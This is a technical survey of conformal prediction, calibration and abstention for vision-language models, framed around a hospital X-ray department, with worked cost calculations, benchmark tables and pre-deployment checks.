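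The medical figures in the table are also doubtful. The columns for MMMU and WorldMedQA-V are identical in all six rows, which is unlikely for two different datasets. The table shows 87% coverage when calibrating and testing on WorldMedQA-V, but in the main results the 16 models' APS coverage on that dataset ranged from 90% to 97%. The medical column may be an accidental copy of the MMMU one, so the 83% on MMMU is better evidence that coverage can fail, though it comes from a single model that Azad and colleagues don't name.

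#### Photographs, drawings and sketches

Fillioux and colleagues ran a cleaner test, changing the images but keeping the classes the same. They fitted each model and set its cut-off on ImageNet photographs, then tested the prediction sets on four variants: newly collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs that earlier classifiers tended to misclassify.

APS reached or nearly reached its coverage target on all four variants with every model tested. LAC and RAPS had lower coverage in several cases. The APS sets were the largest throughout, and they grew most on the hardest variants.

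Suppose calibration on ImageNet gives a LAC threshold of 0.05 and an APS cut-off of 0.95, and a model given a sketch spreads its probability evenly over thirty classes, about 0.033 each. No class reaches the LAC threshold, so the LAC set is empty. APS adds classes until the next one would push the total probability above 0.95, so it returns 28 classes. RAPS penalizes large sets, which stops this growth.

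APS therefore handles unfamiliar images well only when the model's confidence drops. If the model misclassifies the sketch and assigns a wrong class a probability of 0.99, the APS set will almost certainly omit the right answer too. Vision-language models do make such confident mistakes. Sets also have less room to grow on a four-option question than in a choice among 1,000 classes.

Even where overall coverage held, some classes had poor coverage. With CLIP on the photographs that fool classifiers, most classes had APS coverage fairly near 90%, with fewer and fewer classes further from that level. Under RAPS, class coverage was spread almost evenly over the whole range. In some tests, at least one class had no coverage under either score.

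### Repairs and their assumptions

Several recent methods try to make vision-language models' prediction sets smaller or their coverage more even. The three described here all assume that labelled and new images are exchangeable, so none of them restores coverage at a hospital whose images differ from the labelled ones.

#### Adjusting to a new task

*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* addresses the mismatch between a model's training data and the task it is given. CLIP can classify photographs into categories it wasn't trained on by comparing each photograph with a written description of each category. The coverage guarantee still holds because the labelled photographs used for calibration and the new photographs both come from the new task, though the mismatch makes the prediction sets larger. Training the model further on the labelled photographs would improve its accuracy, but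 it would then fit those photographs better than new ones, and coverage would fall below the target.

The proposed method, Conf-OT, adjusts the scores of labelled and new photographs together. It puts their logits in one table and rescales the rows and columns in turn, three times. This is meant to give every photograph the same total weight and every class a weight proportional to its share of the calibration labels. The adjusted values then replace the softmax probabilities in the usual conformal procedure.

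The results below are averages over 15 datasets for one version of CLIP, with a target coverage of 90%. The middle column shows a variant that gives every class an equal share.

| Score | Set size, unadjusted | Set size, equal shares | Set size, shares from labels | Class coverage gap, unadjusted → shares from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 → 9.5 points |
| APS | 9.9 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 8.4 → 7.4 points |
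| RAPS | 8.1 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 8.5 → 7.5 points |

Coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90% in every case, but the proof covers only the variant with equal class shares. Taking the shares from the labelled photographs treats those photographs slightly differently from the new, unlabelled ones, so the scores are no longer exactly exchangeable. The effect should be tiny with many labels per class, but most of LAC's reduction in set size depends on this step. TransCLIP, an older method that also adjusts labelled and new photographs jointly, had coverage of 89.2% with LAC and APS.

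Conf-OT also needs a fixed list of classes, so it would be more suitable for a department that always sorts scans into the same twenty diagnoses than for one that asks a new multiple-choice question about each scan.

#### Giving similar images more weight

Localized conformal prediction aims directly at uneven coverage. For each new image, it gives more weight to the labelled images that resemble it. If $f_i$ is the vector that CLIP computes for labelled image $i$, $f$ the vector for the new image, and $H$ a measure of similarity between 0 and 1, the weight of image $i$ is

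$$w_i = \frac{H(f, f_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H(f, f_j)}$$

Suppose a hospital has labelled X-rays of 900 adults and 100 children. For a new child's X-ray, the weight $H$ is 1 for every child in this set and 0.1 for every adult. The children then have 100/(100 + 90) = 53% of the total weight instead of 10%, so the cut-off depends mostly on them. A further correction to the level of the cut-off keeps average coverage at the target.

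Fuchs and colleagues tested this with four versions of CLIP on nine image datasets, using 1,000 labelled images each time. CLIP's own similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, didn't help and sometimes made the sets larger. They then passed it through an S-shaped curve, with the steepness and midpoint chosen to minimise set size, and this shrank the sets slightly. On a dataset of aircraft types, the average APS set fell from 18.1 classes to 17.4.

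The gaps in coverage between classes barely changed, and coverage of the worst class rose in some cases and fell in others, so the method did little of what localization is meant to do. Fuchs and colleagues also used the same labels to choose the curve and set the cut-off, which the strict guarantee doesn't allow. They had only two settings to choose and 1,000 labelled images, so any loss of coverage is probably small.

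#### Penalising unstable scores

An option can also enter a prediction set because its score happens to be high by chance. Zeng and colleagues give the example of one option whose score averages 1 and hardly varies, and another whose score averages 0 but varies enormously. The second option scores higher than the first almost half the time. The researchers therefore measure how much each option's score changes when they run many slightly different versions of a model or reword the prompt.

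In the simpler version of their method, options' underlying scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. If an option has an observed score $x$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of its underlying score is

$$\frac{\tau^2 x + \sigma^2 \mu}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, a steady score of 3 with variance 0.25 becomes 2.4, while an erratic score of 4 with variance 4 becomes 0.8, so the steady option now ranks first. Zeng and colleagues use such estimates and their remaining uncertainty to compute an r-value, which is low for options that reliably belong near the top. They then use the r-value as the conformal score. They report shorter sets at the target coverage when the variation is informative, and ordinary sets when there is little variation.

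The r-value is a fixed score function, so the usual guarantee applies if the questions are exchangeable, but the published procedure can fall short of it when there are few options. The version of the method that doesn't assume normality ranks the options in each run, so with four options the r-value can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the right answer has an r-value of 0.25 on 75% of questions and 0.5 on another 20%, the 90% cut-off is 0.5. The published procedure keeps only options strictly below the cut-off, which gives 75% coverage. Keeping options at the cut-off as well gives 95% and restores the guarantee, so the method needs this change for multiple-choice questions.

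### When none of the candidates is right

The benchmark questions always include the right answer among their options. When a model writes its own candidate answers, the right one may be missing, which limits the coverage its prediction sets can reach. This limited coverage in Zheng and Zhu's tests.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate this limit before setting a target. They sample 20 answers to each of $n$ labelled questions and write $l_i = 1$ if none of the answers to question $i$ is right and 0 otherwise. The lowest error rate a user can ask for is then

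$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i$$

If 120 of 1,000 labelled questions have no right answer among their samples, $\alpha_{\min}$ is 0.12 and the user can't ask for more than 88% coverage. For a target within that limit, the method finds the smallest sets that miss the right answer on few enough labelled questions to meet the target. This again assumes exchangeability.

Li and colleagues tested five text-only models on six sets of open-ended questions, two of them medical. Coverage typically fell short when the requested error rate was below $\alpha_{\min}$; otherwise it stayed near or above the target. More samples lowered $\alpha_{\min}$, but each additional sample helped less than the one before.

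With few labelled questions, the formula gives a value of $\alpha_{\min}$ that is slightly too low, because the procedure also counts the new question as a possible miss. If 2 of 19 labelled questions have no right answer, the formula gives 2/20 = 0.10, but the lowest error rate the procedure can meet is 3/20 = 0.15. With 1,000 labelled questions, the difference is 0.001.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a correct answer. By default, Li and colleagues accepted an answer if a separate model rated it similar enough to the reference answer. "Fluid around the left lung" and "fluid around the right lung" are similar sentences, but a surgeon needs to know which is correct. A hospital would need a stricter test, which would raise the lowest error rate the method could guarantee.

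### The same difficulties for softmax probabilities

Like conformal prediction, temperature scaling needs labelled questions that represent the new ones, and its calibration holds only on average. In the earlier example of a corrected confidence of 0.96, the model was right for 98% of adults and 78% of children. If half of the patients were children, accuracy would be 88%, but the displayed confidence would still be 96%, eight points too high. Coverage of the conformal sets in this section also falls by eight points, from 90% to 82%, when the share of children rises to half.

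The impossibility argument also applies to probabilities. No set of labelled questions can establish how often a model is right on a kind of image missing from that set. A department that relies on a softmax probability for one patient is therefore making an assumption about the model, as it would be if it treated 90% coverage as a guarantee for that patient.

Temperature scaling does not guarantee coverage at all, so not every failure of coverage should count against conformal prediction in a comparison of the two. They differ more in what a user can do after the data change. Suppose a hospital labels 100 images from its new scanner. It can count how many of the prediction sets contain the right answer and compare average confidence with accuracy, so it can detect a large failure of either method. Computing a new cut-off from those 100 images restores the guarantee for that scanner, although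 with so few images long-run coverage could still be several percentage points off the target. Refitting the temperature on the same images would probably improve the probabilities, but it would not put a bound on the remaining error.

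## Answering, abstaining and referring to a person when errors are costly

When an error costs 20 times as much as a referral, a department should accept only answers that are more than 95% likely to be right. This rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. The compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Erol tested had an average confidence of 0.999 on everyday photographs but answered only 55.6% of the questions correctly. If it did the same on X-rays, the department would accept every answer and expect each one to cost 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. The actual cost per question would be

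$$(1 - 0.556) \times 20 \approx 8.9$$

Sending every image to a radiologist costs 1 each, so the department would do far better without the model.

Recalibration would prevent this loss by lowering the model's confidence from 0.999 to about 0.556. The rule would then refer every image at a cost of 1, so the model would save the department nothing.

### Conformal sets from the same score

Suppose the questions have four options, and the model always gives its answer a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest equally among the other three. The LAC score of the right answer is then 0.001 on 55.6% of the labelled questions and 0.9997 on the others. With a 90% coverage target, the cut-off is 0.9997 and every set contains all four options. If the department answers only when one option remains, it refers every image and incurs a loss of 1, as it did after recalibration.

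That protection depends on the coverage target. At a target of 50%, the cut-off falls to 0.001 and every set contains only the model's answer. The cost is then 8.9 again, even though the sets meet their coverage guarantee.

Even 90% coverage can be too low. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 questions had one-option sets, of which 50 were right, and the other 40 sets listed every option. Answering the 60 and referring the 40 costs (10 × 20 + 40 × 1)/100 = 2.4 per question, more than twice the cost of referring everything. Since one-option sets can be less accurate than the overall target, the guarantee alone ensures that answering them is worthwhile only if

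$$\alpha \leq f \times \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

where $f$ is the share of questions with one-option sets. If half the questions have such sets, the department needs a coverage target of 97.5%. Raising the target usually reduces $f$, which then calls for a still higher target. It is easier to measure the accuracy of one-option sets directly.

### The case that neither method is ready

With either recalibration or conformal prediction, every image here is referred to a person because the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Seifi and colleagues argue that existing scores are generally too weak for safe deployment, whatever a user does with them afterwards. They tested twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. They used one benchmark twice, once asking for short answers and once for long ones.

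The table gives each method's AUROC and answer rate, averaged over the twelve models. The answer rate is the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate at 20% or below. "Passes" is the number of times the model runs per question, including the run that produces the answer.

| Method | Passes | Short: AUROC | Short: answer rate | Sentence: AUROC | Sentence: answer rate | Long: AUROC | Long: answer rate |
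|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
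| Perfect ranking | – | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.70 |

Token entropy here is the spread of the next-token probabilities at the most uncertain point in the answer. It works well for short answers, where one token may decide whether the answer is right, but poorly for long ones, where correctness depends little on any single token. Like semantic entropy, kernel language entropy compares ten sampled answers, but it measures how much their meanings overlap instead of sorting them into separate groups.

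Models often generate answers at a low temperature, which exaggerates the differences between logits and makes most answers look almost equally certain. If two tokens' logits differ by 1, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.73 and 0.27, with an entropy of 0.58. At temperature 0.1, the difference becomes 10 and the entropy falls to about 0.0005. Seifi and colleagues kept the low-temperature answer and ran the model again at temperature 1 to measure its uncertainty.

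The last row of the table can be calculated from the models' accuracy. With accuracy $a$ and a permitted error rate $r$, a perfect ranking lets the model give all its right answers and then add wrong ones until they make up a share $r$ of the answers given, so the answer rate is $a/(1-r)$. For short answers, accuracy was 62%, so with $r = 0.2$ the answer rate would be 0.62/0.8 = 0.78. The best tested method reached 0.51. Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to confident wrong answers that no method ranked low enough.

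A 20% error rate is also far too high for the X-ray department. Each accepted answer would cost an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 times as much as a referral. Answering 51% of questions and referring the rest would cost about 2.5 times as much as referring them all. At this error rate, answering saves money only if an error costs less than five referrals.

The average of 0.51 also hides large differences between benchmarks. On ScienceQA, where the models were right 85% of the time, most methods had answer rates between 0.90 and 0.95. On the college-level MMMU, no method exceeded 0.20.

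These results may make softmax probabilities look worse than they are. Seifi and colleagues computed entropy after the model's sampling filter had kept only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach 90% of the probability. When one token has at least 90% by itself, the entropy is therefore zero, whether the token's probability is 0.91 or 0.999. A department with a threshold of 0.95 needs to distinguish those two cases. On ScienceQA, token entropy at temperature 1 had an AUROC of 0.79, whereas Dang and colleagues found 0.97 for unfiltered softmax probabilities. The two studies tested different models, so the filter may explain only part of the difference.

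### Better scores and better routing

Seifi and colleagues raised AUROC by choosing the uncertainty measure according to the length of the answer. Their router uses token entropy at temperature 1 for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. In a further pass, it lets the model reply "unknown" and flags the original answer if the model does so. The router's average AUROC was 0.79 with three passes, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy with eleven.

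The answer rate hardly changed (0.48 compared with 0.46). The "unknown" replies moved some wrong answers to the bottom of the ranking, which improves AUROC, but the answer rate depends on the wrong answers near the top.

P(true)'s average AUROC rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, whose best answer rates were between 0.53 and 0.65. Much of the larger models' gain came from better accuracy. Seifi and colleagues tested no commercial models, so these answer rates can't be taken as a limit for current frontier systems.

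Another approach is to estimate uncertainty by varying the image. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show a model a picture of a bag. The model answers "pouch" every time it is sampled, so semantic entropy is low. Slightly altered copies of the picture give "pouch", "bag" and "pocket", which reveals the uncertainty. Rewording the question also produces different answers, but they found that much of that variation came from the wording. They report better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods across five models and five benchmarks.

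Training a separate predictor of errors can also help, as Hayes and colleagues' estimator showed. In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues trained a smaller predictor to detect when CLIP misclassifies a photograph, using the image, the predicted class and the other candidate classes. They report that it consistently outperformed softmax confidence. In the same tests, temperature scaling changed the AUROC of softmax confidence by at most 2.3 percentage points on seven image datasets, so recalibration did not remove the need for a better score.

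#### A guarantee for the answers a system gives

Conformal methods can also set an answer rate directly. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, do this for text-only models. They choose an uncertainty threshold from $n$ labelled questions so that the system answers at least a share $1-\alpha$ of new ones. They then bound the accuracy of those answers:

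$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \geq \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)} \times \frac{c}{n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of labelled questions the model gets right, and $1-\beta$ is a lower bound on the share of right answers that the threshold keeps. Suppose a model is right on 620 of 1,000 questions and the user wants it to answer half of them. If the threshold keeps 71% of the right answers, the bound is about 88%. A score unrelated to correctness would keep half of the right answers, and the bound would be 62%, the model's accuracy when it answers every question.

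The bound treats $c/n$, which is only an estimate, as the model's true accuracy. With 100 labelled questions, the estimate could easily be five points too high, so the guarantee isn't strict for small samples. Across six datasets, the answers the method accepted were right 75% of the time on average, and each would still mean a loss of 5 for the X-ray department.

### Letting a set decide what happens next

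Ren and colleagues' robots asked for help whenever a prediction set had more than one option, but a set of two or three options can also guide the next step. For example, a doctor given the set {pneumonia, pleural effusion} could order a test that distinguishes the two.

Suppose that test costs 0.3 and always picks the right option if it is in the set. If the set contains the right answer with probability $\gamma$, testing is cheaper than referral when

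$$0.3 + 20(1-\gamma) < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > 0.965$$

So a cheap test is worth using only if two-option sets contain the right answer more than 96.5% of the time, and average coverage of 90% doesn't establish that they do.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can calculate the expected cost of each action. The set {pneumonia, pneumothorax} doesn't show whether pneumothorax has a probability of 0.45 or 0.05, and the right action may depend on that probability.

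#### Learning when to answer and when to abstain

Tayebati and colleagues trained a policy that chooses between giving one answer, giving a set of answers and abstaining. The policy sets two cut-offs from the LAC scores (1 minus the model's probability) of the right answers to labelled questions. The system usually gives one answer if 1 minus the model's top probability is below the lower cut-off, gives a set if it is between the two, and abstains if it is above the higher one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the cut-offs, rewarding accuracy and penalising large sets and abstentions.

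The results for LLaVA-1.6-13B are averages over five multiple-choice image benchmarks.

| Method | AUROC | Coverage | Set size | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 0.63 | 90% | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| APS | 0.57 | 98% | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| Learned policy | 0.69 | 93% | 2.3 | 0.03 |

The coverage figures aren't directly comparable, because the paper's definition also credits the policy when it abstains instead of guessing wrong. The policy also learned from rewards calculated on the test set, so all its results could be better than they would be on new questions.

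A more basic problem is that the guarantee doesn't cover single answers. LAC guarantees that the right answer is among the options it keeps, at the chosen error level, but the policy may drop all of them except the top one. With the 0.999 model and a 10% error level, the lower cut-off is 0.9997. The model's top answer scores 0.001, far below that, so the system would nearly always give one answer, and 44% of those answers would be wrong. Training could choose a different cut-off, but then the chosen error level would no longer have its usual meaning. Tayebati and colleagues warn that learning may distort the conformal guarantee.

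### What people do with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that sets help people. In a preregistered randomised trial, paid volunteers classified photographs taken from awkward angles, identified emotions in online comments, or labelled names in Wikipedia sentences. They worked without help, with the model's top three options, or with a conformal set from RAPS. Everyone who saw a set also saw its coverage rate, but not the model's probabilities or how it ranked the options.

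Cresswell and colleagues set the conformal target to match the coverage of the top-three lists on the calibration data. On the test data, the sets had these properties:

| Task | Top answer right | Coverage, top three | Coverage, conformal | Average conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 83% | 95% | 94% | 1.7 |
| Emotions | 67% | 94% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Names | 91% | 98% | 98% | 1.8 |

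In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with sets that always contained three options. People given sets were not always faster than people working without help.

Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the uncertainty conveyed by the set's size. But a one-option set also reveals the model's top answer, which an unordered list of three does not. On the photographs, that answer was right 83% of the time, so knowing it could explain part of the gain. A group shown one answer with a calibrated probability would have tested this and directly compared calibrated probabilities with conformal sets. The volunteers also could not refer hard cases to someone else.

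How much a prediction set helps depends on how well the reader can pick the right answer from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes: an expert, who recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set, and a guesser, who picks from the set at random. The expert's accuracy therefore equals coverage. With two-option sets and 90% coverage, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%.

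Some systems require the human expert to choose an answer from the prediction set. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends this design to several experts and derives a lower bound on their combined accuracy. The restriction can stop experts from choosing an unlikely option by mistake, but it also prevents them from giving the right answer when the set omits it. A radiologist should be free to overrule the set for a rare disease with low coverage.

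#### Abstention can mislead doctors

The cost calculation assumed that a referral costs 1 and that the radiologist is always right. If the radiologist is wrong on a share $h$ of referred images, the expected cost of a referral becomes $1 + 20h$. With $h = 0.03$, this cost is 1.6, and the threshold for accepting the model's answer falls from 0.95 to 0.92.

That error rate may depend on how the model abstains. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied hospital clinicians using a decision tool for the causes of acute respiratory failure. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. But it increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that is present. This may be because some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that nothing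 was wrong. An explicit message that the system could not decide might prevent this, but a hospital would need to test it.

#### Evidence from medical questions

Most medical evaluations of conformal sets use exam questions, and many leave out images. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) tested text-only models on subjects including clinical knowledge and college medicine. On average over 100 random splits of the data, the rate at which the sets omitted the correct answer stayed within the chosen limit, and stronger models had smaller sets. Azad and colleagues included clinical images, but their sets typically kept four of six options. Neither study measured whether the sets helped doctors make better decisions.

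### Filtering claims in free text

A radiology report has no list of answer options, so an ordinary prediction set doesn't apply. Conformal filtering instead splits the text into claims and removes the doubtful ones. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) call their version ConfLVLM in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*.

Suppose a report makes four claims about an X-ray.

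| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is enlarged | 0.9 | yes |
| There is fluid on the left | 0.8 | yes |
| A rib is broken | 0.7 | no |
| A feeding tube is in place | 0.6 | yes |

The system keeps claims that score above a threshold. The lowest threshold that removes the error is 0.7, which also removes the correct claim about the tube. ConfLVLM finds this lowest threshold for each labelled report, sorts the thresholds, and uses the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest for new reports. If $\alpha = 0.1$, at least 90% of new reports then contain no errors, by the same ranking argument as for prediction sets. The user can also allow some error in each report.

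Li and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of 500 photographs, using 400 to set the threshold and 100 for testing in each split. They used GPT-4o to check the claims. Without filtering, 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained at least one error, and filtering reduced this to 10.0%. They call these figures claim error rates in the abstract, but count whole responses in the results section. The filter removed 95.3% of the false claims.

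ConfLVLM's low error rate comes partly from empty descriptions, which count as successes because they contain no errors. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) found in *IntroConformal* that ConfLVLM had removed every claim from 57% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. If 10 of 100 descriptions contain an error and 57 are empty, 10 of the remaining 43, or 23%, contain an error.

#### Asking the model to check its own claims

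IntroConformal, by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, also filters claims but scores them differently from ConfLVLM. ConfLVLM's main score uses CLIP to measure how well each claim matches the image. IntroConformal prompts the vision-language model that generated the claim to judge whether it is true. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of photographs, this change raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.82.

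The better score left far fewer descriptions empty. "False share" below is the average share of false claims among those kept, counting an empty description as zero.

| Model | Empty, ConfLVLM | Empty, IntroConformal | False share, ConfLVLM | False share, IntroConformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 25% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% | 23% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 51% | 13% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
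| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 0% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 0% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

After IntroConformal filtered LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, 25% were empty and 91% had no errors, counting empty ones as error-free. About 12% of the non-empty descriptions (9 of every 75) therefore contained an error, roughly half ConfLVLM's rate. IntroConformal didn't always leave fewer descriptions empty. On pictures of particular birds, cars and dogs, it emptied 78% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, compared with 61% for ConfLVLM.

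Both methods also remove many correct claims. Of the claims IntroConformal removed from LLaVA-1.5's photograph descriptions, 41% were false, so it removed about 1.4 correct claims for every false one. ConfLVLM removed 1.9 for every false one. The ratio is worse for more accurate models, which make fewer false claims. With Qwen3-VL-8B, IntroConformal removed between seven and eight correct claims for each false one.

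Omissions don't count as errors under the guarantees, so a filter could delete a correct mention of pneumothorax from a medical report and still meet its target. Li and colleagues also tried ConfLVLM on radiology reports, where a deleted claim may be the important one. A clinician would need to see the deleted claims, perhaps marked as uncertain.

IntroConformal's formal guarantee is also looser than its 10% setting suggests. Because the method tries up to 20,000 thresholds, a correction raises the guaranteed limit on the average false share to 17.0%, and this limit holds with 90% probability. The average again counts empty descriptions as zero.

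The filter also depends on accurate calibration labels. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of these labels at random, the share of empty descriptions rose from 25% to 54%, and at 15% it reached 77%. The filter became stricter, so it also let through fewer false claims. Random labeling errors therefore mainly make the filter discard correct claims, but a checker that consistently accepts one kind of false claim could make it too lenient.

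### What to measure before deployment

A hospital should first check how often the model is right at each confidence level on its own images, using labels it did not use to fit the temperature or the cut-off. To show with 95% confidence that more than 95% of the answers it accepts are right, it needs 59 accepted answers with no errors, 93 with one error, or 153 with three. The figure of 59 follows because a model that is right exactly 95% of the time would make no errors in 59 answers with probability $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. A larger sample is sensible, since even a model with 97% accuracy has only a 17% chance of getting 59 in a row right.

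If the hospital plans to let the model answer whenever a prediction set has one option, those single-option sets need the same test. A confidence threshold should also pass the test on answers just above it, because averaging in very confident answers can obscure a high error rate among answers near 0.95.

The hospital should then check coverage by patient group, scanner and diagnosis. If one image in ten shows a child, a random sample needs about 590 accepted answers to include 59 about children. A condition present in 1% of images would appear only about ten times in a sample of 1,000, so the hospital can add older confirmed cases to test it. It should keep those cases out of the sample that sets the overall cut-off, because they would make that sample unlike the new patients.

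After deployment, a change in the answer rate or the average set size can indicate drift without new labels. Neither measure will reveal that a model has become less accurate if it has stayed confident, so someone also has to check a random sample of accepted answers. Suppose those answers are normally 97% accurate, and the hospital checks 100 a month and investigates if it finds seven or more errors. It would have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If accuracy fell to 90%, it would have about an 88% chance of noticing in the first month.

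A cut-off or temperature fits only one version of a model, so a hospital that uses a commercial model should stay on the same version where the provider allows it, and repeat the checks before switching.
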